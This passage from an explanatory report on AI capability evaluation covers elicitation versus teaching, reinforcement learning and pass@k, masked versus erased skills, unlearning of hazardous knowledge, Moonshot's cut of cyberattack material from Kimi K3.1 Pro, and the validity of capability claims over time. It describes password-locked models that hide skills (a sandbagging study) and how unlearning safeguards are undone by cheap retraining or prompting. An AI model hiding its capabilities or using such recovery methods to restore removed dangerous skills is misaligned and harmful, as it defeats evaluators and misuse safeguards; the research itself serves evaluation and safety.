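With 100 facts and Δ equal to one bit, this comes to about 0.05 bits per example for 10 examples, 0.30 for 179 and 0.10 for 1,000. After 10 examples, the model has learned at most 10 of the 100 facts, so its loss on new questions has barely fallen and EDL per example is low. As the model learns more facts, its final loss drops further below its early losses, and EDL per example grows. Beyond about 180 examples, EDL per example declines because most new examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

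Learning a format can hide this pattern. Suppose a test requires the model to write "The answer is 408". A model can learn this wording from a handful of examples, while the arithmetic might take thousands. EDL per example then drops early, as it would in elicitation, and rises only when the arithmetic starts to improve. An evaluator who stopped at 50 examples might see only the drop and conclude that the model already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

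They also preview the results of companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, among others. Elicitation and teaching showed the predicted patterns. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, that a later task required. The later task then switched from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern and took roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn. Since the researchers controlled what the model had learned, this is good evidence that the pattern depends on what a model can already do when training begins. *Bits That Count* reports experiments using the same measure on a wide range of tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions. When a model already had the skill, a few bits from a single example could often bring out a large part of its best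 performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

EDL has limits as a test of whether a skill was already there. It depends on the training procedure, so an evaluator who trained a skilled model in very small steps could turn a run like A into one like B. Comparisons between models are fair only if the procedure stays the same. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which someone supplies the right answers. And a low EDL doesn't prove that nothing was missing, because a small missing part, such as the shifted row in long multiplication, may take only a few bits to supply.

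### What does reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning raises the same question. Developers commonly train a model to reason by rewarding solutions whose final answers pass an automatic check, without showing it how to solve the problems. Scores in mathematics and programming can rise a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether the model gains new reasoning ability or just becomes more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

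Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model, meaning one that has had only pre-training, solves each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100 is 87%. Now suppose reinforcement learning produces a model that always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 is 60%, far higher than the base model's, but its pass@100 is also 60%, which is lower than the base model's.

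Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models did better when each had many attempts. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already produce, while training on solutions written by a stronger model could enable a model to produce new ones.

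Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes a similar view of post-training in general and compares it to a Formula 1 season. Teams begin the year with a new chassis and engine, then make the car much faster by changing the aerodynamics. The comparison fits a skill that was partly missing before training better than one that was already there and only had to be elicited, since a new front wing is a part the car did not have at the start of the season.

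*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* offers firmer support, although it concerns supervised fine-tuning. A 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 recovered substantial reasoning performance after training on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse. If the 29 solutions had contained most of the skill, the smaller models should have gained more from them, so the large model probably had much of it already. But larger models may simply learn more from each example.

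Critics of Yue and colleagues' conclusion point out that a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning or luck, and that luck becomes more likely with more attempts. On a question with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is correct too. By that standard, the trained model stayed ahead at large k. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained for longer and on more varied tasks could solve some problems that its base model could not solve in any number of attempts. The failure of one set of models to gain new abilities from reinforcement learning in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what longer or more varied training can add.

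Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can each elicit or create capabilities, depending on how the training works. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. In that case the ideal result of reinforcement learning gives response y to prompt x a probability of

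q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × e^(R(x,y)/β) / Z.

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the response, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model writes a correct solution 1% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, with rewards of 1 and 0. If β is 0.1, the probability of the correct solution rises to 99.6%. With a stronger penalty, at β = 1, it rises only to 2.7%. A response with an original probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

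Training can therefore raise a score enormously just by changing how often a model gives responses it could already give. This doesn't show that all such training is elicitation, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly every string of tokens. By that reasoning, a base model would already have almost every skill, much as it would if unlimited training counted. Li and Liu instead consider what a model can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training, which they call its accessible support. On their account, training elicits a capability when it makes responses within this range more reliable, and creates one when it extends the range.

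They expect training to create a new skill mainly where success requires a long series of unlikely steps. If a proof takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it will produce a complete proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A program that checks only finished proofs will find nothing to reward. Developers can get around this by rewarding good intermediate steps, saving partial solutions or giving the model tools.

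The result of this test depends heavily on the sampling budget. Greenblatt and colleagues found that some models password-locked on mathematics produced few correct solutions to reward, even though the skill was in the weights. With a modest sampling budget, such a skill falls outside the model's accessible support, so the test counts training that unlocks it as creating a new skill, even though the researchers had hidden it there themselves.

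### A sharp line, a degree or a cost

Under Lewis's definition, a model had a skill before training only if it already had the whole causal basis for it. Otherwise, training taught the skill rather than eliciting it. This distinction is easy to apply when researchers know what is in the model. A password-locked model, for example, has the whole basis, because the password alone brings the skill out. If EDL per example always fell when training elicited a skill and always rose at first when training taught one, evaluators could use the curves to tell which had happened in ordinary models.

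But the difference between the curves can become too small to detect. In the simplified task with 100 facts, the curve for a model that already knows 95 of them has the same shape as the curve for a model that knows none, but it peaks at about 0.015 bits per example instead of 0.30. A bump that small could easily disappear in real data. Training would then look like elicitation, even though the model lacked the full skill by Lewis's standard.

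Experiments that train only a small fraction of a model's weights show a similarly gradual change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands or tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. A smooth S-shaped curve fits the results, with no obvious point at which elicitation ends and teaching begins.

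For skills with many parts, it makes sense to say that a model had more or less of the skill. The degree should measure how much of the skill's causal basis was present, not how easily training brings the skill out. For example, the locked models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested had all of the skill, but ordinary fine-tuning recovered little of it.

Ease of training is better treated as a measure of the effort and resources needed to get a skill from a model, which is what matters for many decisions. If a few examples are enough to train a model to do something dangerous, people with limited resources may be able to do that training, as Donoway and colleagues warn. This is equally worrying whether the examples unlock a complete skill or supply the last missing part.

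The amount of training needed to bring out a skill doesn't show whether the model already had it. One example may be enough to teach a model to reply "marmalade" when someone asks for the word of the day, even if nothing in the model connected the two before. A well-locked model, by contrast, already has the skill, but bringing it out takes a lot of training.

Whether an earlier report was wrong about a model depends on what was in the weights at the time. To find out, evaluators can go back to the original checkpoint after the trained copy has succeeded. For the model that answered 102, they can test times tables and addition separately, and look for prompts that get it to multiply correctly without explaining how. If one prompt works reliably across many multiplications, the model could multiply all along. If a thorough search finds none, and the original does everything right except shifting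 the row, the model probably had most of the skill already and learned the rest from the ten examples.

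## When training removes a skill, is the skill gone?

Suppose three models each score 90% on a test of chemistry facts with four options per question. Their developers then train them further, and all three drop to 25%, the score that guessing would give.

The training may have done something different to each model. In one, it overwrote the facts and most of the chemistry around them, so the developer would have to teach the subject from the beginning. In another, all the facts are still in the weights, but the model has learned to choose an option at random whenever a question mentions chemistry, which masks the knowledge. In the third, the training overwrote the facts but left the vocabulary and general principles, so a little retraining would restore the facts.

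Under Lewis's definition of a disposition, only the model with the random habit still has the chemistry capability, because only its weights contain the whole causal basis for correct answers. A report that training removed the capability would be accurate for the other two models, although one would relearn the facts far more easily than the other.

### Telling the cases apart

An evaluator who sees only the three scores of 25% needs other evidence. Four kinds are useful:

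| What the evaluator does | Masked | Erased but cheap to rebuild | Erased and costly to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries other prompts | Some may bring out the facts | None does | None does |
| Compares relearning with a model that never knew the facts | Much faster | Faster | About the same |
| Retrains on half the facts and tests the other half | The other half returns | The other half stays lost | The other half stays lost |
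| Looks for the facts in the model's internal activity | May find them | Finds related knowledge only | Finds little or nothing |

If a model gives the right answers in response to a prompt that doesn't contain them, training only masked the skill. Failing to find such a prompt is much weaker evidence that the skill is gone.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that the number of training steps a model needs to recover its score doesn't by itself show whether the information was hidden or gone. A model may relearn a skill quickly because the skill was only masked or because it is easy to rebuild. The ideal comparison is with a similar model that never had the skill, but evaluators seldom have one.

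Retraining a model on part of the lost material can show whether the skill is gone or only suppressed, provided that part doesn't help the model work out the rest. The boiling point of one compound, for example, may help it guess the boiling point of a similar one.

Researchers often inspect a model's internal states by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read an answer from the model's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may be unable to use it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger note that probes fail on models treated with one well-known method for removing knowledge, yet other researchers have extracted the knowledge from those models by prompting.

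### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one task often lowers its scores on others, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But the old abilities may survive. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found in 2024 that a different prompt can restore abilities a model seemed to have lost, according to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026).

Palit and colleagues produced forgetting that partly reversed. They trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, such as their home towns and employers. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model only on new people, whose answers all came from group B's half. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined. No fact about group A appeared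 in the fine-tuning, so the facts that came back must have been in the weights throughout.

The collapse came from a shift common to all of group A's facts. Every new answer lay in group B's half, so training pushed the model's internal states for all facts towards that half. When the researchers subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shift had masked the old facts, while smaller changes specific to each fact were gradually erasing them.

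They saw the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Its recall of old facts recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with randomly chosen answers, but not when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers. In that case, they restored most of the old facts by removing a single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This edit moves the weights partway back to their original values, so it could have put erased facts back, but one direction per matrix leaves little room for many unrelated facts. At the same accuracy on the new facts, the edited model also recalled more of the old ones than it would have if the edit had only rewound the training.

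In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long a skill lasts after a model stops showing it. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in, for example, six ways, then continued training on text that used only three of the six. The share of dropped expansions in the models' own output fell quickly from one half to almost zero. But when a text contained dropped expansions, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next almost as well as possible. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

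The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. If training pushes a weight steadily in one direction, t steps move it a distance of about ηt. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a distance d is therefore roughly

t = d/η for steady pushes, and t = (d/η)² for random ones.

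If the learning rate is cut to a third, a change that training pushes steadily in one direction should take three times as many steps, and one that builds up from random noise should take nine times as many. At the lower rate, the models took about three times as many steps to stop producing the dropped expansions and about nine times as many to lose their internal representations of them. Training therefore suppressed the expansions directly, but erased the representations only as a by-product of accumulated noise.

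The researchers found a similar pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French long before the hundredth step, but its internal states showed signs of losing the language only after that step. When the researchers put French back into the training before the hundredth step, the model recovered it immediately. When they did so later, the model relearned it much less well. An evaluator who counted French sentences could therefore get a score of zero both when the skill was masked and when much of it was gone. In larger models that write code, the pattern appeared only in some cases.

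Forgetting is not inevitable either. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes it to drift in how a model handles its original kind of training text. Including such text in fine-tuning greatly reduced forgetting, even when the model had written the text itself. But learning without forgetting also required enough capacity, so a small model may have to overwrite old skills to learn new ones. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million weights or fewer, far smaller than commercial models.

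### Unlearning

Sometimes developers want a model to forget, for example because it knows too much about dangerous pathogens. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge or tendencies from a model and leave everything else alone. Deeb and Roger define complete removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if, chance aside, the model's weights would now be the same had the true date been 1949. In symbols,

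I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps in guessing another.

Nobody can check this condition directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger retrained on some facts and tested others. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, and collections of largely independent facts, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts in a collection, they retrained the model on four-fifths of them, 628 questions in all, and tested it on the other 157. They then calculated

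recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For facts from pre-training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with all three unlearning methods tested. If the original model scored 75%, for example, the unlearned model would score at least 66% after retraining. Most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning, since the retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

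A model that has completely lost a skill can still have a recovery rate above zero, because it can guess. On questions with four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy, which is a third of 75%. When the researchers taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, two of the three unlearning methods left recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have erased most of what the model knew. But knowledge from fine-tuning may be more superficial than knowledge from pre-training, so a developer who tests an unlearning method only on recently taught facts will probably overrate it.

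To check that their test could detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly contained some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress the answers. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. However, facts that retraining fails to recover may still be there, because each might be hidden in a different place, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

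The test is also harder to apply to skills than to facts. Practice on some programming problems helps with others, so an evaluator can't easily divide the skill into independent parts. The evaluator can instead retrain the model on one removed skill and test a different one that the developer removed in the same way, much as Greenblatt and colleagues did with mathematics and programming in their password-locked models.

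Later work helps explain why knowledge so often survives unlearning. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the weakness of unlearning to suppressors, which training adds while leaving the knowledge in place. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the model's input or its internal activity while it runs. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, warns that these methods may hide outputs while leaving the underlying representation intact.

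In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) report much more lasting results. They found that common unlearning methods mostly change features that the unwanted knowledge shares with ordinary text, such as the general concept of a virus. These changes damage other abilities, and further training readily reverses them. RepSelect instead concentrates its changes on features specific to the unwanted material.

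The researchers tested RepSelect on three models and five kinds of material, including facts about biological hazards and a tendency to flatter users. They retrained each model on related material, then measured the probability it gave to the unwanted answers on questions left out of the retraining. Compared with the original model, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five established methods did. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge stayed within 1–2% of the original.

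These ratios don't show how much knowledge remained. If an older method lowered the probability from 50% to 49%, a method ten times better would lower it to 40%. The measure also compares each model with its original rather than with a model that never had the knowledge, so the result could mean that the knowledge was erased or that it is still there but hard to recover.

Sondej and colleagues also found that longer unlearning initially made unwanted answers less likely than shorter unlearning did, but the effect was less resistant to retraining. A developer who chooses the method with the best result immediately after unlearning could therefore choose one whose effect is less lasting.

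### Leaving the knowledge out of pre-training

Developers can filter training data so that a model never learns a skill they would otherwise have to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out biology text that could also help someone make a weapon. The stricter filter dropped about 8% of the pre-training documents and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tested the models on harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. When the questions didn't show the alternative answers side by side, the filtered models scored at about chance.

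The researchers next trained the models for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of text from the field that had been filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pre-training. In Deeb and Roger's experiment, retraining on 628 questions brought back most of the missing facts. The models and tests were different, but the results are roughly what one would expect if the knowledge was masked in Deeb and Roger's models and absent from the filtered ones.

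Training on unrelated text gave similar evidence. It quickly weakened a safeguard designed to scramble a model's processing of dangerous topics, but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. Unrelated text is unlikely to have taught the biology, so the knowledge was probably still in the safeguarded model's weights. The filtered models can also provide the comparison that relearning tests usually lack, since they share a design with the unfiltered model but never had the knowledge.

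The filtered models could not answer questions about the filtered biology without help from the prompt, but they did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding the scrambling safeguard made them worse at using these passages, but no combination of safeguards held up against every attack the researchers tried.

### Does a removal have to be permanent?

Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, rather than removing it for good. If restoring a skill costs more than getting the same help elsewhere, few people will try, whether the developer erased the skill or masked it. A claim that a skill is hard enough to restore needs to include a modification budget. For example, a developer could claim that no training costing less than $10,000 will restore the skill.

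Training for many steps can be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step runs each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. Their filtering withstood these runs, which is more than most safeguards achieve, but the experiment doesn't show what a group with $100,000 could do.

The difference between masking and erasure matters even to someone who only cares how much effort it takes to restore a skill. Published estimates of that effort reflect the easiest method anyone has tried so far. If the skill is masked, someone may discover a prompt that brings it out, and everyone else can then reuse that prompt with almost no effort. If the skill is erased, whoever wants it back has to supply the missing information, either by training or in the prompt. This may be easy for facts in a public textbook, but it is likely to be harder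 for a skill that takes long practice.

### What did Moonshot remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro?

In October 2026 Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. Moonshot also published results from its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

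| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The fall from 90.5% to 81% is the difference between a version of the model trained with the material and one trained without it, so it doesn't show that either version lost a skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says that Moonshot reduced the capabilities of its newest model, which is true only in comparison with the version trained with the material. Moonshot removed training material but didn't remove the model's ability to hack, since the released model solved well over twice as many of the tasks as K3.

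Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments. This is closer to O'Brien and colleagues' filtering than to unlearning. But they trained their filtered models from random weights, whereas Moonshot started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. Leaving material out of later training would not by itself erase what K3 had learned.

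The missing 9.5 points could have several explanations. The released model may never have learned some techniques that the other version knows. It may be able to do the extra tasks but succeed less reliably, in which case several attempts at each task would close much of the gap. Or it may lack a few of the skills those tasks require, which a little training would supply. The published scores are consistent with all three explanations. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside Moonshot could check the numbers until the weights came out.

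A small cut may still have served Moonshot's purpose. InternetUA reports that the company did not want to publish weights that would advance what models can do in cyberattacks. On Moonshot's test, the version without the cuts would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, while the released version scored slightly below it. So anyone who could already use DeepSeek's model would gain little from K3.1 Pro on this kind of task, unless people can easily raise its score.

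That condition became important in early November, when Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, so even brief fine-tuning probably requires expensive hardware that many individuals can't afford but a well-funded organization can. If such an organization could restore the missing 9.5 points for much less than the cost of training a comparable model, the release extended the limit for that organization, even though the published files scored only 81%.

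## What does change over time do to the validity of a reported capability?

Moonshot's figure of 81% describes how K3.1 Pro did on one test in October 2026. Someone deciding in December whether to use the model wants to know what it can do now, with their own tools and instructions. Inferring this from the figure takes several steps, and the passage of time can undermine some of them without affecting others.

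### Validity belongs to the conclusion drawn from a score

Psychologists worked on this problem long before anyone tested language models. A researcher who gives people an intelligence test sees only their answers but wants to draw conclusions about their reasoning. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that to measure a quality nobody can observe directly, a researcher needs a theory of how it relates to other things and must check whether test results fit that theory. Samuel Messick warned that influences unrelated to the quality can raise or lower a score. For example, an arithmetic test made of long word problems partly measures reading.

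Michael Kane treated validity as a matter of argument. The person using the test states the conclusion they want to draw, lists the assumptions that connect the score to it, and looks for evidence for and against each one. On this view, a test is not valid or invalid in itself, because the same score may strongly support one conclusion and barely support another.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine learning. They write the general form as

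M ∧ A → I,

meaning that the measurements M, together with the assumptions A, imply the inference I. Kane compared the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, since one failed span can cut off the conclusion even if the rest are sound.

ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Other researchers later built a new test set by following the original collection procedure, and the classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on it, though their ranking stayed the same. Conclusions about which classifier was better therefore held for the new photographs, but the original accuracy figures did not.

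Freiesleben and Zezulka analyze five kinds of inference: from test items to similar items, from one benchmark to others, from benchmarks to a task in general, from poor results to a limit on what anyone could achieve, and from a score to a decision. None concerns change over time. That is reasonable for an image classifier that stays the same after training. But a provider can change a language model's weights and keep its name, so a report on a language model needs further inferences.

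### From a score in May to a capability in November

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on May 3 and reports a score s on a task X, such as summarizing contracts. In November a law firm concludes that a product built on the model can do X. The firm's reasoning runs as follows, with each conclusion resting on the one above it:

| Conclusion | What the step assumes | What has to persist |
|---|---|---|
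| The model scored s on May 3 | The record is correct | Nothing |
| It would have scored about s on other items of the same kind | The items were numerous, fairly sampled and absent from its training | Weights and conditions, while the test ran |
| It would have done about as well on other tests of X | Success doesn't depend on one format or source | Weights, if the other tests ran on other days |
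| It could do X in May under the test conditions | The tests cover what X involves | Nothing more |
| The model now behind the name can do X under those conditions | The weights are the same, or the new ones also have the skill | Weights |
| The product can do X in November | Its prompt, tools and limits suit X as well as the test's did | Conditions |

A system needs to stay the same even during a single test. If the provider replaces the weights or edits the hidden instructions halfway through a long run, the score averages the results of two systems and may not accurately describe either.

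The weights can change between May and November as long as the new ones contain a causal basis for the skill. A shared name is weak evidence that they do, as the changes in GPT-4 during 2023 showed. If the firm had tested the product itself in May, it could infer directly from May's product to November's, without separate steps for weights and conditions. That inference would still require both the causal basis and the conditions to persist.

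Repeating the May test in November may not show whether X has changed, because the test itself can become less valid. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later versions, whose scores may then rise without any gain in X. One of Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales, atypicality, rates how unusual an item is, because a system may answer a familiar item from memory. A fair comparison of two versions needs items that are in neither version's training data.

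### Why "can" outlasts "cannot"

A well-supported finding that a system can do a task remains valid if the weights have not changed and the evaluator can recreate the test conditions. The same weights with the same prompt, tools and sampling method will succeed about as often in November as they did in May.

The exceptions are caused by changes outside the model. A model that could name every current head of government in May will make mistakes once one of them is replaced. A model that could break into a certain program may fail once the program's maintainers fix the flaw. In such cases the task has changed, even though its description is the same.

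A "cannot" is less secure, because it depends on how thoroughly evaluators have searched for suitable conditions. Let E(t) stand for all the sets of conditions that evaluators have tried on the weights w by date t, and let S(w,c) be the true success rate under conditions c. The best rate found by that date is

B(t) = the largest S(w,c) for any c in E(t).

The set of conditions evaluators have tried, E(t), can only grow, so the best success rate among them, B(t), can rise but never fall. If X requires 80% success and B(t) is already 85%, "can" stays true. If B(t) is 30%, "cannot" holds only until someone finds conditions that reach 80%. Evaluators must exclude conditions that supply the skill themselves, such as a prompt containing a dictionary. When they try many sets of conditions with few runs each, the best measured rate is partly luck, so they should rerun the set that scored highest.

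Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case shows how hard it is to support a negative conclusion. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used a long-running survey of about 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. These low scores don't show that such outcomes are unpredictable, because the survey was small for its nearly 13,000 variables and left out some important facts. For example, researchers learned in later interviews that a girl whose grades were higher than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions are likely to be poor with the data usually available.

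An evaluator can likewise narrow a claim that a model cannot do a task by reporting, for example, that it failed with this harness and a budget of one million tokens. That report stays true even if better elicitation later shows that the model can do the task.

### How much can better elicitation add?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training. These included teaching it to use tools, asking it to reason step by step, and choosing the best of many answers. To compare improvements on different benchmarks, they asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same result. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, then

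compute-equivalent gain = C′/C.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically took less than 1% of the computing power used for the original training. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power, so Toolformer's gain was more than 20.

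These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results from other papers. Not all of the gains came from elicitation, since Toolformer's weights changed as it learned to call its tools. Many current models also routinely reason step by step and use tools, so an evaluator cannot expect the same gains again.

A more recent estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow, had them summarize old material when their input grew too long, and let them submit up to 999 answers. The average gains from the larger budgets varied greatly:

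| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

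A model may fail a question on Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath only because it ran out of tokens. In a separate set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a budget that evaluators chose for last year's models may understate the capabilities of this year's models even more.

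The 12-point gains call for some caution because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The researchers also counted a problem as solved if any of a model's submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the models learned after each submission whether it was correct, but 8.3 points when they did not. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give that feedback or pick the right submission out of a dozen. Part of the gain therefore comes from correct answers that a model can find but would not deliver in ordinary use.

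Elicitation may still have more to add at the bottom of the table, where the gains are tiny. On HealthBench, repeated submission raised the share of good answers by about 14 points, most of it within three submissions, even though millions of extra tokens hardly helped. McFadyen and colleagues say weak gains may reflect their method rather than the limit of what a model can do.

Evaluators can also change the harness, also called a scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data on 18 models from a public leaderboard that runs models in more than one harness. In the strongest cases, switching from a general-purpose harness to a specialized one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. But on one benchmark, the same switch improved some models and made others worse.

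Other tests found smaller effects on success. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that earlier tests suggested Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses were probably no better for this purpose than METR's own. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points but the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

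These results are compatible if a better harness more often reduces the number of tokens a model needs to complete a task than lets it complete a task it otherwise couldn't. Under a fixed token budget, though, an evaluation may not distinguish these two effects. If a task needs 40 times as many tokens in a poor harness, the model may run out before it finishes, and the evaluator will record a failure.

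### A score needs a theory of capability

When the weights change as well, an evaluator has to decide whether a new score reflects a new level of capability, which depends on what the score measures. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what the capability is. Evaluators seldom state that theory, and Jo and Wilson want them to state it on a card published with the results.

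Most evaluators tacitly use classical test theory, which dates from the early 20th century. It says that

φ = θ + ε,

where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε a random error that averages zero. Capability is then just average performance over the questions. Item response theory, the source of the ability curves in the first section, also takes account of how hard each question is. Two other theories divide capability into skills. Cognitive diagnostic models specify which skills each question requires, and Bayesian network models add that some skills depend on others.

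Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to seven small open models on eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and choosing a word that rhymes, with 20 wordings of each question. The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order but could give different results for a particular model. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting sarcasm and at deciding whether any of five words belonged to a category. Under item response theory, its estimated ability was higher on the category task because those questions were harder.

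The models scored much higher on social reasoning under the network theory of skills than under the simpler theory, even though their answers were the same. The difference came from recommending films, a task that the models did badly and that both theories linked to social reasoning. Under the simpler theory, only weak social reasoning could explain the failures, but under the network theory, missing knowledge of the world could explain them too.

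How testers report a capability can affect whether they conclude that it has lasted. Suppose a new version of a model knows less about films but is otherwise the same. A tester who reports an average score will say that the model has become worse at recommending films. A tester who reports separate skills may say that its social reasoning is unchanged but its knowledge has shrunk. Both can be right, but the average would mislead a law firm that needs the model's social reasoning.

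Jo and Wilson also object to treating everything except the true score as random error. In their experiment, a score on the original wording differed from the average over new wordings by as much as 15 points, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. They therefore add terms for systematic shifts:

φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε,

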